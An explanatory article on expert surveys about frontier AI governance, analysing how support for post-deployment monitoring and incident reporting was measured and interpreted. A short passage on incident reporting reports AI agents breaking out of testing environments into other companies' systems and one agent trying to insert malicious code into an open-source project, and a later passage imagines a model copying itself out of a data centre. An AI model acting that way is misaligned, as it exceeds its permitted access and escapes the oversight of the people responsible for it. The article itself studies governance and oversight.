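# Expert surveys on frontier AI governance: how support for monitoring and incident reporting is measured, and what it shows

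## What these surveys ask and whom they ask

In expert surveys on frontier AI governance, researchers ask specialists what the companies building the most capable AI systems should do to limit the risks. The specialists mostly work at those companies, at universities, or at think tanks and other civil society organisations. Some surveys have a few hundred respondents and others a few dozen. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of 51 people on 50 statements. In each survey, respondents have strongly supported developers monitoring their systems after release and reporting accidents.

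"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where general-purpose models are those that can do many kinds of task. A model at the frontier in 2023 is therefore far behind it now. The term also has no precise threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes it only as "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. Older sources call the companies that develop these models "AGI labs", after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Schuett and colleagues used that term for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had made AGI their stated goal, and extended it to Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research.

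A governance measure is a rule, process or structure meant to reduce risk, such as an outside audit, a legal duty to report or a risk committee on a company's board. The term covers both voluntary measures and those required by law. Schuett and colleagues wrote their statements about companies' internal policies, processes and structures, so agreeing with a statement does not necessarily mean supporting a law that would require the measure.

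### Monitoring and incident reporting

"Monitoring" causes more confusion than any other word in this field, because people use it for at least three activities with different watchers.

In most of these surveys, monitoring means a developer watching its own deployed systems. Schuett and colleagues asked respondents about the statement that developers should "closely monitor deployed systems", including how people use them and how they affect society. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe how companies monitor use. Automated filters screen what users type and what the model answers in real time. Slower, more thorough programs then check the exchanges the filters flagged, and companies periodically review the accumulated logs for failures the filters missed. Automated monitoring still misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite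 Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents they studied in generative AI cloud services. Effects on society are even harder to monitor, because a company's logs record conversations but not their consequences. Bengio and colleagues distinguish "system monitoring" (inspecting a running system) from "ecosystem monitoring" (studying real-world uses and impacts), but the survey statement combines the two.

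A government can also monitor training runs, the long computations that turn data into models, before there is anything to deploy. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers give governments details of current and upcoming runs, including the data and computing power involved. An executive order from President Biden, since revoked, required similar reports for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bengio and colleagues also describe hardware mechanisms that could verify what computations a chip is running, though some need specialised equipment. Schuett and colleagues were right to give the registration of large training runs a separate statement, because a person may want companies to watch for misuse of a finished product but not want the state to see those companies' plans for the next one.

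Outside bodies also collect reports of harm. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository take submissions from the public, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that scans the news. None of them has access to companies' internal information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an accident.

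Incident reporting means telling a government, other developers or the public about accidents and near misses involving an AI system. Wei and Heim count as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from GovAI, the research group that also ran the 2023 survey, describes recent cases in which AI agents broke out of testing environments and got into other companies' systems, and one in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. If a reviewer catches such code before anyone runs it, that is a near miss. Legal definitions of an incident are often narrower.

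The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" only for formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls exchanges between companies "information sharing", and it thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than mandatory reports do. The 2023 survey asked respondents whether they agreed that developers should report accidents and near misses to state actors and to other developers. A respondent who shares the Forum's view could consistently agree with that statement and oppose a law requiring companies to report every near miss.

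### How researchers build a survey

Researchers start with a sampling frame, the list of people they will invite. A pollster studying the general public can draw names at random from a population register. No register of AI governance experts exists, so researchers use their judgement to pick people for their publications or jobs, which gives them a purposive sample. Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations within them, then individuals at those organisations, and added some people from outside those organisations.

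Whoever draws up such a list has already decided what counts as expertise. Someone who has spent twenty years running accident reporting for an airline probably knows more about incident reporting than most machine-learning researchers do, and may well not be on it. (Schuett and colleagues suggested that later surveys include people from aviation and nuclear power.)

A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who answer. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) emailed 203 experts on European AI policy and received 22 responses in the first round, a rate of about 11%. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who didn't answer hold different views from those who did. This is called nonresponse bias, and it can't be detected from the answers alone.

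The researchers also write the statements. They gather candidate measures from what companies already do or have promised, from the research literature and from conversations with colleagues, then condense each into a sentence or two of the form "developers should do X". They keep the statements short because respondents have to judge dozens of them in one sitting. The details lost are mostly the ones people would argue about, such as who receives the report, how soon, and what happens to a company that fails to send it.

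### From answers to numbers

Respondents usually choose from five answers on a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Schuett and colleagues gave the answers values from −2 to 2, with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree". The answers can be summarized by the agreement share, which is the percentage of respondents who somewhat or strongly agree, and by the mean agreement, which is the average of the values.

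These can come apart, as an invented example shows. Ten people rate two measures, A and B:

| Answer | Value | People choosing it for A | People choosing it for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Somewhat agree | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Somewhat disagree | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strongly disagree | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agreement share** | | **90%** | **60%** |
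| **Mean agreement** | | **1.0** | **1.0** |

For A the values add up to 1 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 10, and for B to 6 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 10, so both means are 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0. Yet A has mild support from nearly everyone, while B has six strong supporters and two opponents. The means alone would make the two measures look equally popular, and the agreement shares alone would not show that B's supporters feel far more strongly. Two measures can also have the same agreement share but different means. If nine people strongly agreed with a third measure and one was neutral, its agreement share would be 90%, the same as A's, but its mean would be 1.8.

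Interpreting the mean, unlike interpreting the share who agree, also requires assuming that the step from "neither" to "somewhat agree" is equal to the step from "somewhat" to "strongly agree". Respondents' answers don't show whether this is true.

Schuett and colleagues left "I don't know" answers out of the means but included them in the total when calculating percentages. Suppose the two neutral people in column B had said "I don't know" instead. The agreement share would still be six out of ten, but the mean, now over eight people, would rise to 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, even though nobody's support for the measure had increased.

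### Should, would and will

Researchers ask experts what should be done, what would work, and what will happen. A high number means something different for each of these three kinds of question.

"Developers should report near misses" is a question of the first kind. A person who agrees with it probably holds some factual beliefs, such as that near misses are common enough to learn from and that whoever receives the reports will read them. But the answer also depends on how much that person values public safety relative to a company's secrets or the cost of compliance. Two experts could share every factual belief and still disagree. Later events cannot show that either was wrong about what should be done, though they may undermine the factual beliefs behind their answers.

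Whether a measure would work is a factual question, and researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a reporting system captures the incidents it is meant to capture. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer (2015), who estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reaching the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. It is much harder to estimate how many crashes those reports prevented, because researchers would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without them. The problem is worse for the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers. Such events are rare or have never happened, so a year without one is weak evidence that the measures in force worked.

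Only predictions of what will happen can be scored as forecasts. If an expert gives an event a probability *p*, one common score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so better forecasters have lower averages over many questions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, published in July 2026, includes predictions about who will hold frontier AI capabilities in 2035 and how those capabilities will be governed. Anyone could check these predictions then, if their wording is precise enough.

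A survey can mix these kinds of question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They put it at 10% or more in 18 of 24 risk areas if things went on as usual. Almost no outcome could disprove a 10% forecast for one area, but the 18 forecasts together imply that catastrophe should occur in about two or more of those areas, which events could contradict. The experts also judged a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", in which five areas remained above 10%. The difference between the two sets of estimates shows how well the experts expect the mitigations to work. Nobody can observe the actual effect, because at most one of the two scenarios will happen.

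Ojanen and colleagues asked respondents to rate each statement twice, for how likely it was and how desirable. One statement was that the EU would set up new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels. The experts tended to find greater citizen participation desirable but rather improbable. If the researchers had asked only whether the EU should do it, a reader might have mistaken the experts' support for a prediction that it would happen.

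### Why so few people answer, and why governments listen

The samples are small partly because the field is small. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people and thought that this covered a large number of the leading experts in a "relatively small field". Larger surveys tend to use a broader definition of an expert. The Council on Foreign Relations reached 350 people by asking specialists in foreign policy. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had 166 respondents on a narrower topic, the thresholds at which a model should trigger extra precautions. A larger sample is not automatically better, because adding people who have never thought about training runs does little to improve an estimate of what specialists think about them.

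Policymakers turn to these few people because they have little other evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They find that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world remains limited, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking. Most of the records needed to show whether monitoring and reporting reduce harm would have to come from monitoring and reporting themselves, so for now policymakers rely on expert opinion instead. In its first report, released in July, the UN's scientific panel on AI described governments as making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty" (UN, 2026).

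Researchers try to include AI company staff because much of the missing knowledge is held inside the companies. Their answers call for caution, however, because they are being asked about duties that would fall on their employers. In a 2026 survey of 111 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, respondents worried that Washington's dependence on the industry's expertise left it open to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

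## The 2023 survey of 51 experts on what AI labs should do

Schuett and colleagues, seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ran the best-known of these surveys, which is also one of the earliest. It was open from 26 April to 8 May 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and the researchers could find no public effort to write standards specifically for companies trying to build AGI. On 4 May, while the survey was open, US Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies to the White House to discuss the risks of AI.

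In the researchers' simple model of how such standards develop, companies experiment with different measures, good practice emerges, standards bodies draw on it, and legislators eventually turn the standards into law. The researchers mainly wanted to help good practice emerge by finding out which measures already had broad support among experts.

### Who answered

The researchers chose whom to invite in four steps. They selected sectors (AGI labs, academia, civil society, and a mixed group of government, consulting firms and other tech companies), then organisations within them, then individual experts, and finally added people from elsewhere. They judged expertise by a person's role and by the number, quality and relevance of their publications, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing.

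The researchers invited 92 people, and 51 answered. They note that this response rate of 55.4% is high compared with earlier surveys of AI experts. A high rate was to be expected, because they had chosen people partly for their willingness to take part.

Twenty-five of the 51 respondents (49%) worked at AGI labs, the kind of company whose duties they were judging. Thirteen worked in academia and 13 in civil society (six at think tanks and seven at other nonprofits). One person each chose "other tech company", "consulting firm" and "other", three preferred not to say, and nobody chose "government". These figures add up to 57 because respondents could choose more than one sector. The paper's table gives the labs' share as 43.9%, which is 25 out of the 57 selections.

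Thirty-three of the 51 respondents let the researchers publish their names. Eleven of these listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one listed Anthropic. None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, though some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked at those companies. The "lab" answers therefore come disproportionately from one company. Outside the labs, the named respondents include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, two staff members of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and one person from GovAI itself.

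Many of these people had worked on severe risks from AI for years before the survey. In 2025 The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two evaluators to assess the paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both rated it highly. But *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists the possible over-representation of "safety-minded respondents" among the paper's main limitations. Schuett and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that their list was probably biased towards experts they knew. The criticism of the sample seems right to me, but how much it matters depends on how the results are used.

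The answers are good evidence of what specialists in AGI safety and governance thought in the spring of 2023, but not of what AI researchers in general thought.

### Fifty statements in eleven minutes

After consenting, respondents read definitions of "AGI", "AGI labs", and "AGI safety and governance practices". They then rated up to 50 statements on the five-point scale or answered "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional. Between 36 and 39 people answered each optional statement. The questionnaire ended with questions about gender and workplace and a box for practices the researchers had missed.

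The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. The 51 respondents gave 2,285 ratings, or about 45 each, which leaves less than 15 seconds per statement even if reading the definitions took no time. That is long enough to recognise a familiar idea and say whether one likes it, but too short to work out what a reporting duty would cost or who would read the reports.

On 5 May, three days before the survey closed, the researchers held a one-hour online workshop and invited the same 92 people, of whom 21 came. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The researchers also reminded people there to fill in the survey, so some respondents may have answered after hearing their colleagues' views, though it is not known whether this changed any ratings.

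Workshop participants also raised difficulties that the survey's short statements don't cover. They pointed out that if a company identifies and discloses a risk, the disclosure could become evidence in a lawsuit against it. They worried that competition law might hinder practices that require companies to cooperate. They also listed as an open question how a company can monitor the use of its systems while respecting users' privacy. The first two problems bear directly on incident reporting, and the third on monitoring. A respondent could be aware of all three and still select "strongly agree", because the statements cover what labs should do but not how they should do it.

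To prevent anyone from tracing answers to respondents, the researchers collected names and opinions in separate questionnaires and published the ratings but not the demographic data or free-text responses. Lab employees could therefore endorse a duty their employer disliked at little personal risk. Withholding the data also means that outsiders cannot recalculate the comparisons between sectors. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and report where they departed from it. For example, they dropped a planned set of regressions because the sample was too small.

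### Support for monitoring and incident reporting

Under the monitoring statement, developers should closely watch their deployed systems, "including how they are used and what impact they have on society". Forty respondents strongly agreed, ten somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed. The agreement share was therefore 98% and the mean agreement 1.75, which Schuett and colleagues round to 1.7 in their text.

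The statement on reporting asked labs to tell "appropriate state actors" and one another about any accidents and near misses. The researchers gave an AI incident database as an example of a channel. Thirty-nine people strongly agreed, ten somewhat agreed, one strongly disagreed and one didn't know, for an agreement share of 96.1% and a mean of 1.72. The two-point gap between the agreement shares amounts to one person's answer. If the "I don't know" response were excluded, the share for reporting would also be 98%.

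Agreement was high throughout the survey. Across all 50 statements, the average agreement share was 85.2% and the overall mean was 1.39. Only 4.5% of the ratings expressed any disagreement. Seven statements, including the one on monitoring, tied for the highest agreement share at 98%, and a majority agreed with 49 of the 50. The 96% support for incident reporting therefore does little to distinguish it from the other statements. The researchers suspect that the statements' abstract wording contributed to the high agreement.

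The share of respondents who strongly agreed distinguishes the statements better. More than half strongly agreed with 28 of the 50 statements. The share was 78.4% for monitoring and 76.5% for reporting. Monitoring ranked sixth by mean agreement and reporting ranked tenth. Assessing a model's risks before deployment ranked first, with a mean of 1.90 and 47 of the 51 respondents strongly agreeing.

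The researchers took some of their statements from what labs already did or planned to do. One of The Unjournal's evaluators, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety*, suspected a selection bias in which lab staff approve statements that describe their own labs' practices. Such a bias would affect support for monitoring more than support for incident reporting. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already described how they monitored their systems, and Schuett and colleagues strongly suspected that Anthropic did so too, so lab staff who supported monitoring were mostly endorsing existing practice. The statement on incident reporting came from the literature, and the researchers found no public account of how far any lab was doing it. Lab employees who agreed with that statement were, as far as outsiders could tell, asking their employers to do something new.

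Both statements can also be read in different ways. The survey did not define "accident" or "near miss", so one respondent may have pictured a chatbot giving dangerous advice and another a model copying itself out of a data centre. It is also unclear whether "deployed systems" includes models that a company uses only in-house, such as to write its own code. On a separate, optional statement that labs should treat such internal deployments much like external ones, 28 of 36 people agreed and the mean was only 0.97. Some respondents who wanted close monitoring of public products may have wanted lighter monitoring of internal ones.

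### Telling others before release

Several other statements concern passing information to governments or competitors. They did noticeably worse:

| What labs should do | Agreed, of those who answered | Agreement share | Strongly agreed | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor deployed systems and their uses | 50 of 51 | 98.0% | 78.4% | 1.75 |
| Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 49 of 51 | 96.1% | 76.5% | 1.72 |
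| Share information about security threats and incidents with each other | 35 of 38 | 92.1% | 52.6% | 1.49 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 40 of 51 | 78.4% | 37.3% | 1.06 |
| Notify state actors before deploying a powerful model | 37 of 51 | 72.5% | 25.5% | 0.90 |
| Notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 16 of 38 | 42.1% | 10.5% | 0.44 |

Support seems to fall when a company must inform a named party, and to fall further when it must do so before release. Neither feature alone can explain the drop. The reporting statement names both governments and rival labs, yet almost everyone agreed with it. Some of the survey's most popular statements also concern work before deployment, including risk assessment (1.90), third-party audits (1.80) and red teaming, or attacks on the model by external testers (1.76).

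Combining the two fits the results better. Five of the ten statements with the lowest means would have a lab give outsiders information about a model, or access to it, before release. These are the last three in the table, notifying people whom a model will harm (0.89), and letting researchers from other labs scrutinise it (0.72). Third-party audits are an awkward exception, since auditors also see the model early. But a lab "commissions" its auditors, so it presumably chooses them, whereas it cannot choose its government or its competitors. Perhaps respondents disliked the company losing control over who learns of its plans.

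That is a guess, and the researchers' own guesses don't settle the question. They speculated that people hesitated over registering training runs because the statement didn't specify which state actor was "appropriate". But the reporting statement didn't specify this either, and it lost almost no support. They also suggested that respondents may have considered notifying other labs infeasible rather than undesirable. Commercial secrecy could be another explanation, but lab employees, who have the most secrets to protect from competitors, gave scrutiny by other labs a mean score of 1.22, compared with 0.25 among everyone else.

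A simpler reason may be that it is easier to see why a regulator would want to hear about an accident than why it would want advance notice of a release. Advance notice is useful only if the recipient can act on it, and the survey did not mention any power to delay or stop the release. In 2023 a respondent could reasonably have doubted that a government office would know what to do with the notice.

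The ratings do not show which of these explanations is right. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, and the statements differ in what the company discloses, to whom and when, and in whether respondents had to rate them. To isolate the effect of timing, a researcher would have to ask some respondents about a duty to notify before release and others about an otherwise identical duty to notify after release.

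The low agreement in the bottom row, notifying other labs, mostly reflects neutral and "I don't know" answers rather than opposition. Of the 38 people who rated it, 16 agreed, 11 were neutral, six didn't know and five disagreed. The effect of "I don't know" answers is even clearer for enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks. Only 56.9% of the 51 respondents agreed with it, but 13 didn't know, and 29 of the remaining 38 agreed. The researchers concluded that they should have explained the term more accessibly.

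### Lab staff compared with everyone else

In the paper, lab respondents had an overall mean agreement of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The differences between labs and each of the other groups were statistically significant, though the test counted each person's many ratings separately. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues concluded in *New Survey*, a June 2023 summary, that the experts closest to the technology showed the highest average agreement. This is striking because one might expect people to resist duties that would fall on their own employers.

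However, the overall means do not match the paper's table of results by sector. Averaging the 50 statement means in that table gives about 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead of lab staff. Giving more weight to statements that more people answered would not restore the reported ranking, because academics agreed more with the compulsory statements than with the optional ones, so their average would rise. The table also lists 11 respondents each for academia and civil society, while the text gives 13. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the claim that lab employees were the most supportive deserves little weight.

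The sectors hardly differed on monitoring and incident reporting. The mean score for monitoring was 1.72 among lab staff and 1.82 among both academics and civil society respondents. For incident reporting, it was 1.71 among lab staff, 1.73 among academics and 1.64 among civil society respondents. The researchers found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement.

They warned, though, that with so few people such tests "can be capricious and may lack sensitivity". Some of the gaps between groups are large enough to be worth noting, even if chance could have produced them. Lab staff's mean score for notifying a state actor before deployment was 0.55, compared with 1.45 among academics and 1.00 in civil society. Lab staff also gave less support to registering training runs (0.87, against 1.64 and 1.00) and to pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous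 capabilities (1.36, against 1.91 in both other groups). These measures would let a government see a lab's plans in advance, or would make the lab stop. Reporting an accident afterwards does neither, which may partly explain why lab employees supported it as much as everyone else did.

Civil society respondents were the least supportive of labs giving each other early notice of a model or early access to it. Their mean for notifying other labs before deployment was 0.00, compared with 0.72 among lab staff and 0.80 among academics. Their mean for letting other labs' researchers scrutinise a model was 0.17, compared with 1.22 among lab staff and 0.33 among academics. They did support another form of cooperation between labs, giving the sharing of security information a mean of 1.67, the highest of the three groups. However, only a handful of them answered these optional statements.

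### Fifty more proposals

When the researchers asked what was missing, respondents proposed another 50 practices, by the paper's count. That count is slightly high, because two entries both call for realistic models of catastrophic risk and another largely repeats the statement on registering training runs, with more detail about what to register. Two ideas came from more than one person: an internal review board and a "merge and assist" clause, which is a promise to stop competing with another developer that is close to building AGI safely and to help it instead.

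Several of the proposals would add substance to the original statements on monitoring and reporting. One respondent wanted labs to save logs of interactions with their AI systems, which are needed to reconstruct an incident afterwards. Others suggested that labs protect whistleblowers and agree on best practices for incident reporting. One wanted labs to predict publicly how often harmful incidents would occur. Outsiders could then compare a lab's record with its prediction, which they can't do if the lab only promises to report accidents.

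Another respondent proposed an annual report comparing the predicted and actual effects of a lab's work, along with the evidence and assumptions behind them. This would extend monitoring from individual conversations to the effects on society mentioned in the original statement. Someone else suggested that labs report to an international non-governmental organisation committed to human rights and democratic values, a recipient the researchers' statements did not include.

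No one rated these ideas, so the list shows what some of the experts thought of, but not how many would have agreed. Schuett and colleagues took the suggestions as a sign that their original 50 practices were not enough for good governance of AGI labs, and recommended that later surveys include them.

### How the researchers and others used the results

Schuett and colleagues hoped labs would compare their own practices with the list to find gaps. They also hoped the results would help American regulators and legislators set priorities, EU negotiators decide how the AI Act should treat general-purpose models, and the British government draft rules following its 2023 white paper on AI. They wanted to inform technical standards as well, including the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the European standards that were to accompany the AI Act.

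Some of the researchers' advice went further than the ratings. They wrote that labs needed to improve their risk management, and urged labs to appoint a chief risk officer, form a risk committee on the board and set up an internal audit team. The Unjournal's second evaluator found it difficult to see how the results supported this conclusion. The objection is partly right, because the researchers asked respondents what labs should do but not what labs were doing. For that, they relied on public information, which suggested that the labs had none of these structures. Their advice is reasonable if that information was complete, but it is not a finding of the survey.

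The survey statements did not specify when labs should adopt each practice. The researchers acknowledged that some respondents may have read them as applying immediately and others as applying only as AGI approached. Agreement that labs should report near misses therefore does not show when respondents thought reporting should begin. The answers, given in May 2023, also predate most of the experience with AI agents that act on their own over long periods, so the experts answered before seeing many of the incidents that reporting rules now have to cover.

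Within weeks, *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), a proposal for regulating the most capable models that shares authors with the survey, cited the figures in support of outside scrutiny. A footnote lists the share of respondents who supported each measure: 98% for third-party model audits and red teaming, 94% for increasing scrutiny with a model's capabilities, 87% for third-party audits of a lab's governance, and 84% for giving independent researchers access to deployed models. The footnote gives the sample size as 51, but only 37 people rated the statement on governance audits, which was optional.

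## Surveys that ask whether a measure would work and how it should be designed

Respondents to the 2023 survey said what labs should do, but not whether a given measure would reduce a given risk, what should trigger a report, or who should act on it. The following year, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would work against four kinds of harm, in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. For the survey on thresholds published in August 2025, Schuett and colleagues asked in much more detail about one type of rule, which requires a company to act when its model crosses a preset line, such as a dangerous capability.

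Noemi Dreksler of GovAI helped run both the 2023 survey and Uuk's, and Jonas Schuett led both the 2023 survey and the one on thresholds. This overlap makes the questions easier to compare, but an unnoticed flaw in how these researchers pick experts or word statements could affect all three surveys.

### From 37 measures to 27

Uuk and colleagues first collected 37 measures from academic papers, industry reports and policy documents. A measure could qualify if, for example, experts had recommended it for similar risks or it had worked in a related field. In a preliminary survey, 15 people rated the whole list, and no measure was rated extremely effective by a majority of them. Participants in a workshop that discussed the list thought that only a portfolio of measures would be enough, and worried about leaving companies to manage the risks alone.

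The researchers used this feedback to shorten the list. They dropped three of the five lowest-rated measures: labels for AI-generated content, limits on deepfakes, and automatic restrictions on users with a history of misuse. They merged the other two, ethics reviews and a rule that two people must approve critical decisions, into a broader item called "risk-focused governance structures", which also included chief risk officers, board risk committees and internal audit teams.

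Incident reporting was also part of a merged item. The list of 37 had one entry for reporting harms, accidents and near misses to governments and other developers, and another for sharing intelligence about security threats. The final list combined them as "safety incident reports and security information sharing". A respondent who thought that threat intelligence would protect power grids but that accident reports would achieve little could not express that view. The 2023 respondents rated the two separately and supported both, so the merger may not have changed much, but the 2024 ratings don't separate support for one from support for the other.

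### Who answered in 2024

The researchers invited 303 people with expertise in AI safety or in how AI affects critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons risks or discrimination. They found these experts through Google Scholar, papers they considered influential, recommendations and their own professional networks. Seventy-six people (25%) completed the survey. Another 29 started but did not finish it, and the researchers excluded their answers. They attributed the low response rate partly to the August holidays and the survey's length.

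In the 2024 survey, only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, although industry experts made up 17.2% of those invited. This implies that about 12% of the invited industry experts responded, compared with 27% of the academics and 29% of the people at nonprofits. In the 2023 survey, about half the respondents worked at AGI labs. Both groups of respondents supported incident reporting, so its popularity doesn't depend on who employs them. But the 2024 survey included very few industry experts, who are best placed to know whether an internal report would reach the right person.

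Of the 76 respondents, 29 specialised in AI safety, 14 in discrimination, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in weapons risks and eight in critical infrastructure. The published percentages for each risk include ratings from all 76, so most of the 91% who said that a measure would reduce the risk from biological and other such weapons specialised in something else.

### Which measures they expected to work

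Respondents said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks if the providers of the largest general-purpose models implemented it. The risks, which came from the EU's AI Act, were disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Besides the usual five answers, respondents could choose "I don't know" or "not feasible". They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

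In the table, the first figure in each cell is the agreement share and the figure in brackets is the share who strongly agreed. The last column gives the share of respondents who put the measure in their top ten.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias and discrimination | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91% (58%) | 72% (36%) | 91% (58%) | 70% (33%) | 55% |
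| Third-party audits before deployment | 79% (34%) | 62% (29%) | 87% (43%) | 79% (46%) | 64% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 82% (36%) | 70% (29%) | 86% (47%) | 78% (43%) | 53% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 68% (33%) | 51% (22%) | 84% (46%) | 66% (24%) | 42% |

More respondents agreed that incident reporting would work than any of the other 26 measures for three of the four risks, though its lead was sometimes small. It led third-party audits by three respondents on CBRN risks and risk assessments by two on democratic processes. Its lead is more convincing among those who strongly agreed. For both critical sectors and CBRN risks, 44 of the 76 respondents strongly agreed that reporting would work, more than for any other measure.

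On bias, incident reporting only tied for sixth place. The top measure, with 80%, was giving vetted outside researchers advanced access to models. This makes sense, because a model that marks down job applicants from one group may produce thousands of decisions that each look ordinary. The pattern shows only when somebody compares them, so there may never be an "incident" to report. Respondents similarly thought safety drills suited sudden emergencies better than slow-moving harms such as bias.

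The 91% for CBRN risks is harder to explain, because a report about a biological attack comes after the attack. Reporting can prevent such an event only if it covers warning signs, such as a failed attempt or a bypassed safeguard. Several respondents stressed near misses and speed in their comments. Many compared the measure to reporting in aviation, and some wanted clear procedures and incentives for those who report. One worried that the recipients could get more information than they can handle.

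Respondents wrote about 120 pages of comments. The researchers read them with help from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which spotted initial patterns and shortened summaries. People then reviewed the results. The comments show what some respondents were thinking, but the researchers did not publish how many people made each point.

### Filtering is not quite monitoring

This survey had no item on monitoring in the broad sense of the 2023 statement, which included effects on society. The nearest item was input and output filtering, which the researchers defined as monitoring for dangerous outputs, such as malware or the genome of a virus, and for inputs that break a company's usage policy.

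The ratings reflect that narrower definition. Support was highest for CBRN risks (84%), where a filter can look for recognisable content, and lowest for democratic processes (51%). A single political message a model writes may be harmless, and whether it is part of a manipulation campaign depends on who posts it, how often and under what name. To find out, a company would need to study accounts and effects over time. The 51% therefore doesn't show doubt about monitoring as a whole. When the researchers asked for missing measures, respondents suggested real-time monitoring of models' performance and experiments on models already in use, both of which are closer to the 2023 statement.

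### Choosing ten measures

Respondents who rate measures one at a time can agree with all 27, but choosing ten means leaving out 17. If people had picked at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the lists (10 ÷ 27). Filtering appeared in 42%, only slightly more. Incident reporting appeared in 55%, but third-party audits overtook it with 64%.

One possible reason is that people building a package want a measure that acts before release, and add reporting to catch what audits miss. The respondents' explanations partly support this, as several favoured measures that stop risks before they escalate. However, the researchers warned that differences between the two rankings might simply reflect inconsistent answers to a long and complicated survey.

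The AI safety specialists substantially raised overall support for incident reporting. The published percentages imply that about 20 of the 29 safety specialists (69%) chose it, compared with about 22 of the other 47 respondents (47%). The gap for audits was similar but smaller, at roughly 76% of safety specialists and 57% of the others. The specialists in infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination still chose reporting more often than chance would predict, but less often than the overall figure suggests.

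### Ideal conditions and the count of feasible measures

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This helps make their answers comparable, since otherwise one person might rate a strict, well-funded reporting system and another a neglected web form. But it also means that every rating depends on those assumptions, so the 91% is the share of respondents who expected reporting to reduce a risk under those conditions.

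Assuming good execution and oversight probably helps some measures more than others. The main practical doubt about incident reporting is whether companies will notice incidents, admit to them and send the details to someone who can use them. Good execution and oversight largely remove that doubt. The main doubt about filtering is that a determined user can get past even a well-run filter. Respondents may therefore have discounted the main weakness of reporting but not that of filtering.

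Some respondents objected that the measures' success depended heavily on such "ifs", and the researchers accepted that the ratings might be too optimistic. Later evidence supports the objection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents in which 12 companies set out how they will manage severe risks. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less on monitoring for novel risks after deployment. The median score for risk treatment overall was 21%, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still have reached only 54%. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more than it writes down, but these commitments are still a long way from "well executed". An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published that November, describes the overall effectiveness of developers' safeguards as uncertain, even though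 the number of companies with such frameworks had more than doubled.

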